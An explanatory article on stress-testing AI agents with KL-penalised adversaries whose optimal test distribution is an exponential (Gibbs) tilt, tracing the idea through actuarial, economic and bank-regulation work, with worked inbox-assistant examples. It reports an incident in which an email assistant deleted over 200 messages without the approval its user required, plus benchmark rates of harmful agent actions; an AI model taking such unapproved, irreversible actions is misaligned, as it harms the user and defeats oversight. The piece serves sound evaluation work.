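# KL-regularised adversaries for stress-testing agents: how Gibbs-tilted test distributions trade worst-case risk against plausibility

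## Average-case and worst-case testing of agents

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a program that drives a car or a language model that reads someone's mail and calls software tools. Stress testing an agent means measuring how badly it behaves in situations harder than its usual ones. One family of methods chooses these situations with an adversary, a search procedure that looks for situations where the agent does badly but is penalised for straying from a realistic mix. When the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, the adversary's best choice has an exact formula. Actuaries, economists and bank-risk researchers worked with versions of that formula long before anyone applied it to AI agents.

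### The parts of a test

Take an office assistant: a language model with access to one person's email and calendar, plus tools to search, send and delete. A **scenario**, written x, is everything about a test that the adversary may choose, such as the contents of the inbox, the wording of the request, or a search tool that times out. The **loss** L(x) is a number for how badly the assistant does in that scenario, with higher meaning worse. Here it can be the number of messages the assistant deletes without permission. (Papers on reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, usually work with a return J that is better when higher. Setting L = −J converts one into the other.)

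The **reference distribution** P gives each scenario its probability in realistic use, and its **support** is the set of scenarios with a probability above zero. Testers have to construct this distribution from logs, a simulator or somebody's judgement.

In most benchmarks, the task list serves as an unstated reference distribution. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models in a sandbox office with 500 emails, 300 calendar events and 26 tools. Each model attempted 690 tasks, and a program compared the final state of the sandbox with the correct one. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, took a harmful wrong action, such as emailing the wrong person, on 1.9% of tasks. *BARC-Bench* (2026) used 110 benign workplace requests spread over nine synthetic environments. The safest of its four model configurations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, committed at least one violation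 in five attempts on 27.3% of tasks, so at least 5.5% of its attempts contained a violation. The two studies' figures can't be compared directly because they tested different models and counted different things as harm. Both figures are averages over a chosen list of scenarios, and a different list would have produced different figures.

### What the two simple tests miss

The average-case test draws scenarios from P, runs the agent and reports the mean loss, an estimate of E_P[L] (the average of L when scenarios come from P). The mean is the right measure for many purposes, but this test is poor at finding rare disasters. Suppose one scenario in 10,000 makes the assistant wipe a mailbox. A test with 690 independent draws misses that scenario about 93% of the time, and a tester who wants a 95% chance of meeting it at least once needs about 30,000 draws. An assistant that handles a million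 requests a day would meet it about 100 times daily. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) reports the same problem in driving, where aggressive cut-ins and other high-risk events are so infrequent in recorded traffic that ordinary logs often fail to expose an agent's weaknesses.

Even over a very large sample, the mean loss does not distinguish rare, severe failures from more frequent, mild ones. A loss of 100 that occurs once in 10,000 scenarios contributes 0.01 to the mean, the same as a loss of 1 that occurs once in 100.

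Average performance can also mislead when the test scenarios leave out the conditions that cause failure. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost more than 200 emails to OpenClaw, an autonomous assistant, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, and it had done well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Her main inbox was much larger. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explained that the agent's working memory filled up, and the software lost her instruction when it compressed the earlier part of the session to make room. Yue called it a "rookie mistake", as Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*.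 Her weeks of trial were in effect an average-case test that didn't include such a large inbox. Styles and Miller note the same weakness in their own sandbox and treat their completion rates as an optimistic estimate of reliability in deployment, because a real inbox holds thousands of old messages and spam.

The opposite approach is to ignore P and search for the scenario with the highest loss, max L(x). Without constraints, the search finds scenarios in which every tool returns a false confirmation, the function labelled "archive" deletes, and the user's message contradicts itself in each line. Any assistant fails there, so the test can't distinguish a careful one from a reckless one, and the failure gives the developer little to fix. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about simulated robots, where an unreasonably strong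 adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task. If a real attacker will write the emails, their frequency in ordinary use doesn't matter, and security testers are right to look for the worst input they can find. But when the question is about deployment among ordinary users, a worst case is hard to act on without knowing its probability.

Picking the hard cases by hand doesn't resolve the dilemma. In *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints*, Breuer and Csiszár (2013) explain that handpicked scenarios can misrepresent a bank's risks, either by omitting dangerous scenarios or by including ones that are too implausible.

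### The game between adversary and designer

A middle course lets the adversary choose a whole distribution of scenarios, the **test distribution** Q. The adversary picks Q to raise the average loss, while the designer picks the agent, π, to lower it:

min over π, max over Q, of E_Q[L_π(x)]

This min-max game is zero-sum, because whatever one side gains, the other loses. An unconstrained adversary does best by putting all of Q's probability on the single worst scenario, so the game is useful only with some constraint on Q.

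Much of the literature studies the whole game, in which the agent trains against the adversary. This is hard because each time the agent improves, its weak points move and the adversary has to find them again. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) describes finding the equilibrium, the pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating, as potentially prohibitive for the neural-network controllers used in practice.

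Testing a finished agent requires only the adversary's half of the problem. Because the agent stays fixed, L is a fixed function of the scenario, and the tester solves one maximisation instead of looking for an equilibrium. In finance, *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) similarly takes an investment portfolio as given and computes how badly that portfolio could do, whereas the economists whose work it builds on also solve for the best decision. The Q that results from testing an agent is specific to that agent, because a different agent has different weak points and the adversary would build a different test distribution for it.

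### KL divergence as a charge for implausibility

The KL divergence from P to Q compares the two distributions scenario by scenario. Draw a scenario from Q, work out how many times likelier it is under Q than under P, and take the logarithm of that ratio. The average over many draws is the divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · log(Q(x)/P(x))

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives any probability to a scenario that has zero probability under P.

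Two outcomes are enough to see it work. Suppose that in realistic use 99% of sessions involve an ordinary inbox, where the assistant deletes nothing it shouldn't, and 1% involve an overfull one, where it wrongly deletes 100 messages. An adversary that raises the share of overfull inboxes to 10% pays

0.9 · log(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.01) = −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144 nats.

The table has the same calculation for other shares. Its last column subtracts a charge of 20 units of loss for each nat.

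| Share of overfull inboxes under Q | KL(Q‖P) in nats | Average loss | Average loss − 20 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (same as P) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 50 | 17.7 |
| 100% | 4.61 | 100 | 7.9 |

With that penalty, the adversary does better with an even split than with a test made up entirely of overfull inboxes. The penalty per unit of divergence is the **temperature**, τ, which is unrelated to the temperature setting that controls randomness in a language model's output. A low τ penalises severe tests only lightly, and a high one keeps the test close to ordinary use. The best Q reweights P by exp(loss/τ), and here it gives overfull inboxes a share of about 60%. The average loss under this Q minus the penalty is 18.1, which is the **soft worst-case loss**. It lies between the average loss of 1 under P and the worst loss of 100. A tester can instead set a fixed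 limit on the divergence, the **KL budget** δ, and let the adversary use all of it.

The best argument for using KL(Q‖P) to measure implausibility is statistical. Suppose an observer sees a run of scenarios and must judge whether they came from P or from Q. If they came from Q, each one shifts the logarithm of the odds towards Q by KL(Q‖P) on average. At 0.14 nats, ten scenarios typically move the odds by a factor of about four, so a skeptic could still believe that they came from ordinary use with some bad luck. At 1.61 nats, the factor is about ten million. A small divergence therefore means that the test distribution is hard to distinguish from the reference with limited data. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) use divergence this way in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, to surround a trusted model with others that are hard to distinguish from it on finite data.

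The argument makes KL a reasonable candidate, but Breuer and Csiszár acknowledge that no set of axioms singles it out over other divergences for measuring risk. They also raise an objection, important for agents, that a distribution at finite divergence from P cannot put probability outside P's support. They don't consider this a serious obstacle in practice, because adding distributions from outside the support whose expected losses are close to those already in the set barely changes the answer. That reasoning works for a portfolio whose value varies smoothly with prices, but an assistant that behaves perfectly on a small inbox can still wreck a large one. If Yue's test inbox had been the reference distribution, no adversary with a KL penalty would have found the deletion, at any temperature.

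### Where the idea comes from

This reweighting comes from insurance. In 1932 the actuary Fredrik Esscher published a transform that multiplies a probability density f(x) by e^(hx) and rescales the result so that it integrates to one. For a normal distribution with variance σ², this moves the mean by hσ² and leaves the variance unchanged. If x is a loss with mean 10 and standard deviation 5, then h = 0.2, which corresponds to τ = 5, moves the mean to 15. Statisticians later adopted the transform for estimating the probabilities of rare events, because it brings large, rare values near the centre of the distribution, where approximations and simulations work better. Physicists know the same exponential form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, which is why τ is called a temperature and the adversary's best Q is called a **Gibbs-tilted distribution**.

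The adversary, which Esscher's transform lacked, came from control theory, the study of how to steer a system such as an aircraft or an economy. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, trace the idea to work by Jacobson in 1973, which Whittle and others developed. Their decision maker doubts his model of the economy, so he plans as though a "perverse nature" will choose the worst model from a set around his own. Hansen and colleagues formulate this as a penalty game, where nature is penalised for diverging from his model, and as a constraint game, where the divergence has a fixed limit, and show how the two correspond.

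A decision maker who trusts his model completely but dislikes risk in a particular way follows the same rules of behaviour. He values an uncertain future by the soft worst-case loss, τ · log E_P[exp(L/τ)], with its sign reversed. A tester can therefore describe this loss as the outcome of a game against an adversary or as an average that weights bad outcomes heavily, because the two are mathematically equivalent. Economists also had to decide how much doubt is reasonable, and Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, used the probability of mistaking one model for another as a guide.

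The term "stress test" and the concern with plausibility both come from bank regulation. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, wanted stress scenarios to be plausible and severe and to suggest ways of reducing risk. In *How to Find Plausible, Severe and Useful Stress Scenarios*, Breuer, Jandacka and colleagues (2009) turned this into a procedure that defines a region of plausible scenarios and searches it systematically for the worst loss. Breuer and Csiszár (2013) replaced single scenarios with distributions over scenarios, replaced the region with a limit on KL divergence, and proved a theorem that gives the worst distribution explicitly. Their work is the closest precursor of the method for agents, but in practice testers usually have to run an agent to find its loss, whereas a bank can compute its loss in a scenario from a pricing formula.

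In Breuer and Csiszár's more general treatment, the size of the plausible set still "has to be chosen by hand". Supervisors are still working on how to judge plausibility. At the European Central Bank, Vallotto (2025) developed indicators for the severity and plausibility of the adverse scenarios in the EU-wide stress tests. Hur (2025), in *Robust Stochastic Outperformance under Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity*, returns to the exponential tilt and suggests using it to generate stress scenarios for banks and insurers, with a single parameter to set the severity.

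Machine learning borrowed the idea of an adversary from control theory, at first without a KL penalty. Pinto and colleagues trained simulated walkers, swimmers and hoppers while a second learner pushed at them, for instance with a force on the hopper's foot. The robot and the adversary took turns learning, each while the other was held fixed. On four of the five tasks, over 50 training runs each, the robots earned a higher average reward than robots trained by a standard method, even with the adversary switched off. The fifth task, balancing a pendulum, was too easy to show a difference. The adversary was restricted only in how much force it could apply, which does little to rule out implausible disturbances. A small push at exactly the wrong moment of every stride stays within this limit but would almost never happen by chance.

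*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still starts from the zero-sum game, but later work has changed how the adversary is restrained. The 2023 paper on bounded rationality rewards both players for keeping their actions random, which makes the game easier to solve but doesn't tie the adversary to any record of what really happens. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* adds that tie by limiting the adversary's KL divergence from a model of natural driving as it controls the surrounding traffic. The optimal adversary is then the Gibbs-tilted distribution.

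## Setting up the game and solving for the adversary

With a price on divergence, the game between the adversary and the designer becomes

min over π, max over Q, of E_Q[L_π(x)] − τ · KL(Q‖P)

The first term is the average loss in the test, and the second is the adversary's penalty for departing from P. Games like this belong to distributionally robust optimisation, the study of decisions that perform well under the worst distribution in some plausible range. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) call the inner maximisation "nature's subproblem" in their survey of the field, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. For KL, solving it takes only a few lines of algebra.

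### Deriving the best test distribution

The agent stays fixed, so L(x) can stand for its loss in scenario x. The derivation starts from a guess at the answer and then shows that nothing beats it. The guess is

Q*(x) = P(x) · exp(L(x)/τ) / Z, where Z = E_P[exp(L/τ)]

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging turns this definition into an expression for the loss:

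L(x) = τ · log(Q*(x)/P(x)) + τ · log Z

Now put that expression into the adversary's objective, for any Q whatever. The KL charge is τ times the average of log(Q/P) over Q, so P cancels:

E_Q[L] − τ · KL(Q‖P)
= τ · log Z + τ · E_Q[log(Q*/P) − log(Q/P)]
= τ · log Z − τ · KL(Q‖Q*)

This step is like completing the square. Z doesn't depend on Q, so the adversary's choice affects only the last term. The KL divergence in that term is never negative and is zero only when Q equals Q*. The Gibbs tilt Q* is therefore the unique best test distribution, and the adversary's best score is the soft worst-case loss, τ · log E_P[exp(L/τ)].

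The last line also shows that an adversary using any other Q falls short of the best score by exactly τ · KL(Q‖Q*). Sampling noise aside, a tester who finds only some of the hard scenarios will therefore underestimate the soft worst-case loss.

Kuhn and colleagues derive the same result by a different route. They prove Donsker and Varadhan's formula, which expresses KL(Q‖P) as the supremum of E_Q[f] − log E_P[exp(f)] over all bounded functions f. Setting f = L/τ gives an upper bound on the adversary's score, and the Gibbs tilt attains it. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026), which studies decision makers who doubt their prior beliefs, treats the tilt as the benchmark case before considering other divergences.

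In finance, the equivalence between doubting a model and disliking risk can be quantified. *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (2026) considers an investor whose loss is the negative logarithm of her final wealth. A KL penalty of τ per nat then corresponds to a relative risk aversion (economists' usual measure of distaste for gambles) of 1 + 1/τ, so a penalty of 1 corresponds to a risk aversion of 2, and a penalty of 0.2 to 6.

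The derivation needs Z to be finite. It always is when the loss has an upper limit, as with a score between 0 and 1, but it may not be when the loss is an open-ended count. Suppose the assistant deletes n messages without permission with probability 1/2^(n+1), so that each further deletion is half as likely. If τ is 1/log 2 (about 1.44) or below, the exponential weights grow at least as fast as these probabilities shrink, and the adversary's score is infinite. If the probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially, as in a power law, the score is infinite at every temperature. Breuer and Csiszár separately analyse the budget form of the problem when the usual regularity conditions fail.

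P is often a list of N recorded sessions, each with weight 1/N. Session i then gets probability exp(L_i/τ) divided by the sum of exp(L_j/τ) over all sessions j, which is the softmax of the values L_i/τ. Faury, Tanielian and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, call the resulting distribution a "Boltzmann adversary". *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) points out that it changes how likely the recorded cases are but not which cases are possible. This limit makes the choice of P very important.

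### From the average to the worst case

As τ grows, L(x)/τ shrinks towards zero in every scenario, so the weights exp(L(x)/τ) all approach one and Q* approaches P. The soft worst-case loss falls towards the average loss under P, E_P[L].

As τ goes to zero, all the probability moves to the scenario with the highest loss. If several scenarios tie, they share it in proportion to P. The soft worst-case loss rises to the highest loss in the support of P, which may be much lower than the loss in the worst scenario anyone could devise.

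For temperatures in between, it helps to write the tilt in another way:

Q*(x) ∝ exp( [L(x) − τ · log(1/P(x))] / τ )

The expression in square brackets is the scenario's loss minus a penalty for its rarity. A scenario that is ten times rarer than another gets just as many tests if its loss is higher by 2.3τ (2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10). Because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of rarity, a test made up entirely of a one-in-a-thousand scenario has a penalty of 6.9 nats, and one made up entirely of a one-in-a-million scenario has a penalty of 13.8, only twice as much. If τ is small compared with the differences in loss, a higher loss can easily outweigh either penalty.

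### An example with four kinds of scenario

Suppose a tester sorts an office assistant's scenarios into four classes and scores the assistant's loss on each from 0 to 1. Routine requests have probability 0.900 and loss 0.05. Ambiguous requests, such as "clear out the old stuff", have probability 0.080 and loss 0.30. Tool failures have probability 0.019 and loss 0.70. Contrived scenarios, in which every tool gives a false confirmation, have probability 0.001 and loss 1.00.

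At τ = 0.2 the weights are 0.900 · exp(0.25) = 1.156, 0.080 · exp(1.5) = 0.359, 0.019 · exp(3.5) = 0.629 and 0.001 · exp(5) = 0.148. They add up to Z = 2.292, and dividing each by Z gives the shares in the table's τ = 0.2 row. The soft worst-case loss is 0.2 · log 2.292 = 0.166.

| Temperature τ | Routine | Ambiguous | Tool failure | Contrived | Expected loss under Q | KL in nats | Soft worst-case loss |
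|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (Q = P) | 90.0% | 8.0% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 86.4% | 9.9% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.100 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| 0.2 | 50.4% | 15.6% | 27.5% | 6.5% | 0.329 | 0.82 | 0.166 |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 3.5% | 45.3% | 47.9% | 0.809 | 4.26 | 0.383 |
| 0.05 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 4.5% | 95.5% | 0.986 | 6.59 | 0.657 |
| Zero (limit) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.000 | 6.91 | 1.000 |

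At τ = 1, the test distribution is hardly distinguishable from ordinary use. At τ = 0.2, about a third of the tests involve tool failures or contrived scenarios, and half are still routine. At τ = 0.05, almost all the tests come from a class that accounts for one session in a thousand. A KL penalty alone doesn't keep tests plausible, and here only a fairly narrow range of temperatures gives a useful mix.

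As τ falls, a class's share of tests grows while its loss is above the average under Q and shrinks once the average exceeds its loss. Ambiguous requests, with a loss of 0.30, peak at about 16% of tests, just above τ = 0.2. Tool failures peak at half of all tests near τ = 0.12, where the average reaches their loss of 0.70. They are 19 times as likely as contrived scenarios under P, and they remain more common under Q until τ falls to 0.102, where the loss gap of 0.30 between the two classes equals τ · log 19.

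### Least divergence for a given severity

A tester could make a test harder in many other ways. What recommends the Gibbs tilt is that, among all distributions with the same expected loss, it has the smallest divergence from P. This follows from the identity in the derivation. If some other Q has the same expected loss as Q*, the loss terms cancel and what remains is

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q*‖P) + KL(Q‖Q*)

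Every alternative pays for the tilt's divergence and then pays again for its distance from the tilt.

A tester can reach an expected loss of 0.329 by replacing 26.8% of an ordinary test with contrived scenarios. The resulting mixture has a KL divergence of 1.28 nats from the ordinary test. The tilt at τ = 0.2 reaches the same expected loss with a divergence of 0.82 nats, because it also draws on tool failures, which do a fair amount of damage and are much more common than the contrived scenarios. After ten scenarios, this difference of 0.46 nats typically makes the odds against the scenarios having come from ordinary use about a hundred times longer for the mixture than for the tilt.

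Breuer and Csiszár connect this property with the maximum entropy method in statistics, which picks the distribution closest to a prior guess among those that match some known averages. Several sets of axioms single out KL divergence as the measure of closeness for that method. Risk measurement has no such axioms, so the tilt is optimal only for a tester who has already accepted KL as the measure of implausibility.

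The trade-off also has a precise rate. Write β for 1/τ, so that a higher β means a harder test, and differentiate log Z with respect to β. The first derivative is the expected loss under Q*, and the second is the variance of the loss under Q*. The divergence is β · E_Q[L] − log Z. As β rises, therefore,

- expected loss rises at the rate Var_Q(L)
- KL divergence rises at the rate β · Var_Q(L)

Dividing the rate of change of the expected loss by that of the divergence shows that, at the margin, an extra nat of divergence raises the expected loss by τ. The adversary increases the divergence until the gain from an extra nat falls to the penalty on it. Each further nat adds less to the expected loss than the one before. In the example, the first 0.82 nats raise the expected loss by 0.25, while the 2.3 nats added as τ falls from 0.1 to 0.05 raise it by only 0.18.

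The variance also explains why the test changes abruptly between τ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1. Under P the variance is only 0.013, because nearly every session is routine. As τ falls, the variance climbs to about 0.12 near τ = 0.16, where mild and severe scenarios are both common, then drops to 0.004 at τ = 0.05, where nearly every test is contrived and the adversary has little left to gain.

For gentle tilts, Faury and colleagues expand log Z around β = 0. The soft worst-case loss is then roughly the mean loss plus its variance divided by 2τ, both taken under P. At τ = 1, this approximation gives 0.090, close to the exact value of 0.091. At τ = 0.2, it gives 0.115 while the exact value is 0.166, because the mean and variance under P capture too little of the long tail of rare, severe losses. The exact formula is therefore the better choice when the loss is skewed.

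### A price or a budget

If the adversary has a KL budget δ to spend instead of a price to pay, the solutions are the same Gibbs tilts. To see why, take the tilt at some temperature τ and let δ be its divergence from P. By the identity, every Q satisfies

E_Q[L] ≤ τ · log Z + τ · KL(Q‖P)

A distribution within the budget can therefore reach at most τ · log Z + τδ, and the tilt reaches exactly that. Faury and colleagues give the general formula, in which the worst expected loss within the budget is

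min over τ > 0 of ( τδ + τ · log E_P[exp(L/τ)] )

Unless the loss is the same everywhere, the tilt's divergence rises steadily as τ falls, from zero to log(1/p), where p is the probability under P of the worst scenarios. Each budget in that range therefore corresponds to one value of τ. In the example, a budget of 0.82 nats and a τ of 0.2 produce the same test, and the adversary cannot use more than 6.91 nats. A tester can vary either the budget or τ to trace the same curve of expected loss against divergence. Hur treats the two as interchangeable settings for the severity of a financial stress scenario. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* derives the tilt from its budget using a Lagrange multiplier, the standard way to replace a constraint with a penalty.

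The budget form bounds the assistant's average loss in deployment. If real use differs from the tester's P by at most 0.1 nats, in an unknown direction, the average loss is at most 0.148, compared with 0.083 under P. The adversary reaches this maximum at a temperature of about 0.39. The bound is a mathematical guarantee, but it holds only if 0.1 nats is a true limit and the tester knows the loss in each class.

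The budget and penalty forms respond differently when the tester changes the units of the loss. If the same assistant is scored from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, a KL budget of 0.82 nats still picks out the same test, and the worst expected loss is a hundred times larger. A penalty coefficient of 0.2 has to become 20, or the test will consist almost entirely of contrived scenarios. Breuer and Csiszár note that the worst expected loss within a fixed set of distributions is a coherent risk measure, which must scale with the loss in this way. The soft worst-case loss at a fixed penalty coefficient doesn't, so it isn't coherent.

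The penalty and budget forms can also rank agents differently. Compare the assistant in the example with one whose loss is 0.17 in every scenario. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the example assistant has a soft worst-case loss of 0.166, which is slightly better than 0.17. With a budget of 0.82 nats, its worst expected loss is 0.329, while the constant-loss assistant stays at 0.17 and is far better. The rankings differ because the penalty form reduces the adversary's score for shifting probability towards severe scenarios, whereas the budget form makes no deduction within the limit. In economics, *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) notes that decision makers with a penalty and those with a budget are observationally equivalent, yet rank the available options differently.

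### Pass/fail losses

Many agent tests record only whether the agent failed. The loss is then 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and the tilt becomes very simple. Every failing scenario has its probability multiplied by exp(1/τ), every passing scenario keeps its weight, and Z rescales the total. If p is the probability of failure under P, the share of failures in the test is

p · exp(1/τ) / (1 − p + p · exp(1/τ))

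so the odds of failure rise by the factor exp(1/τ). The overfull inbox of the previous section was a case of this kind, with a loss of 0 or 100 and a price of 20. There exp(100/20) is about 148, which turned odds of 1 to 99 into 148 to 99 and gave overfull inboxes their share of 60%.

The adversary multiplies the probability of every failure by the same factor, so failures keep their relative likelihoods. At any temperature, a failure that is 19 times more common than another in realistic use is also 19 times more common in the test. As τ goes to zero, Q* approaches P restricted to the failures, and its KL divergence from P approaches log(1/p) nats.

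This makes a large difference in the four-class example. Suppose the tester counts tool failures and contrived scenarios as failures and everything else as a pass, so that p is 0.02. At τ = 0.2, tool failures make up 71% of the tests and contrived scenarios 4%. Because the adversary gains nothing under a pass/fail loss by preferring an outlandish failure to an ordinary one, contrived scenarios never exceed 5% of the tests at any temperature, whereas they made up 95% under the graded loss at τ = 0.05.

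The drawback is that this loss ignores severity. A scenario in which the assistant archives one wrong message counts the same as one in which it wipes the mailbox, so the tests mostly contain common, mild failures and few of the rare disasters. Which loss a tester should prefer depends on what the test is for.

*GIFT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same algebra to fine-tune language models on worked solutions. The reward is 1 for the token (a word or piece of a word) that appears in the worked solution and 0 for all others. The tilt multiplies that token's probability by a constant and leaves the odds among the others unchanged. In the zero-temperature limit, all the probability goes to that token, so keeping the temperature above zero keeps the other tokens possible.

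*Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) applies conditioning on failure to finance. It defines a failure as a loss above some threshold and studies P given that event. As the threshold rises, the risk factors concentrate on the most likely ways of producing such a loss. The approach ties plausibility to the baseline model and needs no handpicked shocks. When an agent's failures are rare and have a few dominant causes, the tilted test distribution should concentrate in a similar way. If the failures have many unrelated causes of similar likelihood, the distribution will be spread across all of them.

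### When the order of play matters

So far the designer has moved first and the adversary has responded to a finished agent. If the adversary must instead commit to a test distribution before the designer picks an agent, it can never do better and may do worse. If the value of the game is the same in both orders, the min and the max can be exchanged, and there is a single hardest test distribution on which no agent can score better than that value.

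The adversary's score can depend on who moves first. In a small example, two scenarios are equally likely under P, and the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. One agent fails only in the first scenario, and the other only in the second. At τ = 0.2, an adversary that sees the agent tilts towards the scenario where it fails and scores 0.863. If the adversary has to commit first, its best choice is the even split, which incurs no KL penalty and scores 0.5 against either agent. Seeing the agent first therefore raises the adversary's score by 0.363.

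Suppose the designer instead tosses a coin at the start of each session to decide which agent to run, after the adversary has fixed its test distribution. The expected loss is then 0.5 in both scenarios, so the adversary cannot increase it by tilting the distribution. Both orders of play give 0.5, which removes the gap between them.

Sion's minimax theorem of 1958 gives general conditions for an exchange, along with some mild requirements of continuity:

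- Each player's set of options is convex, meaning that any mixture of two options is also an option.
- At least one of the two sets is compact, which for finitely many numbers means bounded and including its own edges.
- The objective is convex in the designer's choice and concave in the adversary's.

When the list of scenarios is finite, the adversary maximises a concave objective over a convex, compact set. The set of all distributions over a finite list is compact, and it is convex because a mixture of two distributions is also a distribution. The objective is concave because expected loss is linear in Q and the KL divergence subtracted from it is convex, as Kuhn and colleagues show. With infinitely many scenarios, such as all possible emails, compactness needs a more careful argument.

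For the designer, the theorem requires mixed policies like the coin toss. If she can draw an agent at random from any mixture, the expected loss is linear in the mixing probabilities and the conditions hold. If she instead trains one neural network, she chooses its weights, and the loss is generally not convex in them, since averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. A network of fixed size also may not be able to reproduce a mixture of two others. A language model samples its words at random, but it does so from one set of weights, which is not equivalent to drawing among whole agents. The designer could restore the mixture by training several networks and picking one at random for each session, though an equilibrium might require a great many.

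Without these conditions, an equilibrium may not exist, so training that alternates between the two players may have nothing to converge to. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* proves convergence only for idealised updates that solve each step exactly. The adversary's solution for a fixed agent still holds, because its derivation doesn't depend on how the agent was built.

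Substituting the adversary's solution into the game reduces it to an ordinary minimisation of τ · log E_P[exp(L_π/τ)] over agents π. Faury and colleagues tested a closely related approach on decision rules learned from the logs of an earlier system, using four classification datasets and 20 runs on each. Compared with a method that penalises variance, training against a tilt of fixed temperature gave a lower error on two datasets and a higher error on the other two. When they recomputed the temperature during training, their approach gave a lower error on three of the four. These were single-step decisions, so the task was very different from that of an agent working through an inbox.

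### KL penalties as hedges

KL penalties are also common in training the agents themselves. A typical scheme rewards the agent for success and penalises it for departing from a reference policy. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) show in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* that such an agent is in effect hedging against an imaginary opponent that alters its rewards.

Take a single decision, with reference policy π₀ and a price of τ per nat. The opponent may subtract an amount Δ(a) from the reward of each action a, as long as

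Σ π₀(a) · exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1

This limit prevents the opponent from cutting every reward at once, so it has to offset some cuts by raising other rewards. Its most damaging choice is Δ(a) = τ · log(π(a)/π₀(a)), which cuts the reward of exactly those actions that the agent takes more often than the reference policy does. If the agent's policy is optimal, all its actions have the same reward after the tampering, so the agent cannot gain by changing its policy.

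Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world, where an agent earns 5 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. On the square beside the goal, the adversary reduces the reward for moving to the goal and raises the reward for moving towards the water. A stronger KL penalty makes the agent robust to larger reward cuts but lowers the value the agent achieves.

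The adversary in a stress test is also a KL-regularised policy. Its actions are scenarios, its rewards are the agent's losses, and its reference policy is P, so the same result applies to it. In the four-class example at τ = 0.2, the imaginary opponent moves the loss on every class to the soft worst-case loss of 0.166. It lowers the loss on contrived scenarios from 1.00 and on tool failures from 0.70, and raises the loss on routine requests from 0.05.

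This protects a tester somewhat against measuring the loss wrongly. If the true losses differ from the measured ones by amounts within the opponent's limit, the average true loss on the tilted test is still at least 0.166. But the limit rules out errors that overstate the loss on average under P, so a tester who exaggerates the harm of one class is protected only if he understates the harm of another. The agent is protected only against changes to the rewards for actions it already has, so a KL penalty in an assistant's training is no evidence that it can cope with an overfull inbox.

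## Choosing the reference distribution

The adversary can only reweight the scenarios in P, so the tester's choice of P determines which failures the test can find and what counts as plausible.

### Where a reference comes from

Testers have five main sources for P, and "plausible" means something different in each.

| Source of P | A scenario is plausible if | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
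| Deployment logs | it has already happened | future users, new tools, people who opted out of logging |
| Hand-built catalogue with weights | its authors thought of it and gave it a high weight | whatever the authors didn't imagine |
| Simulator | the program's rules and settings often produce it | anything the program doesn't model |
| Learned generator | it resembles the training data | cases too rare for the model to have learned |
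| Pretrained language model | it reads like the model's training text, given the prompt | people and settings with little public text, such as private office mail |

Only logs provide counts of real events, but they record how people used the previous version of the agent. If an assistant keeps getting bulk deletions wrong, users stop asking for them, and those requests appear in the logs less often than they would with a better assistant. A logged conversation also contains the old assistant's replies, so a tester can safely replay only the part before the first reply.

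Using a finite set of records also causes a mathematical problem when features of a scenario, such as the exact delay of a tool, vary continuously. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out that a continuous distribution lies outside every KL ball around such a set. A tester can avoid this by sorting scenarios into classes and comparing the shares of each class, but then the adversary can't distinguish a bad case from a mild one in the same class.

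The weights in a hand-built catalogue are guesses. An error of a factor of ten in a weight distorts the test as much as an error of 2.3τ in the loss. At τ = 0.2, that is a loss error of 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is more than most testers would tolerate.

A simulator can be as simple as a range of equally weighted settings. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) train simulated robots against an adversary that distorts their observations. Their reference distribution P is uniform over all readings within a fixed distance of the true one, so it treats every distortion in that range as equally plausible, even if a real sensor would never produce it.

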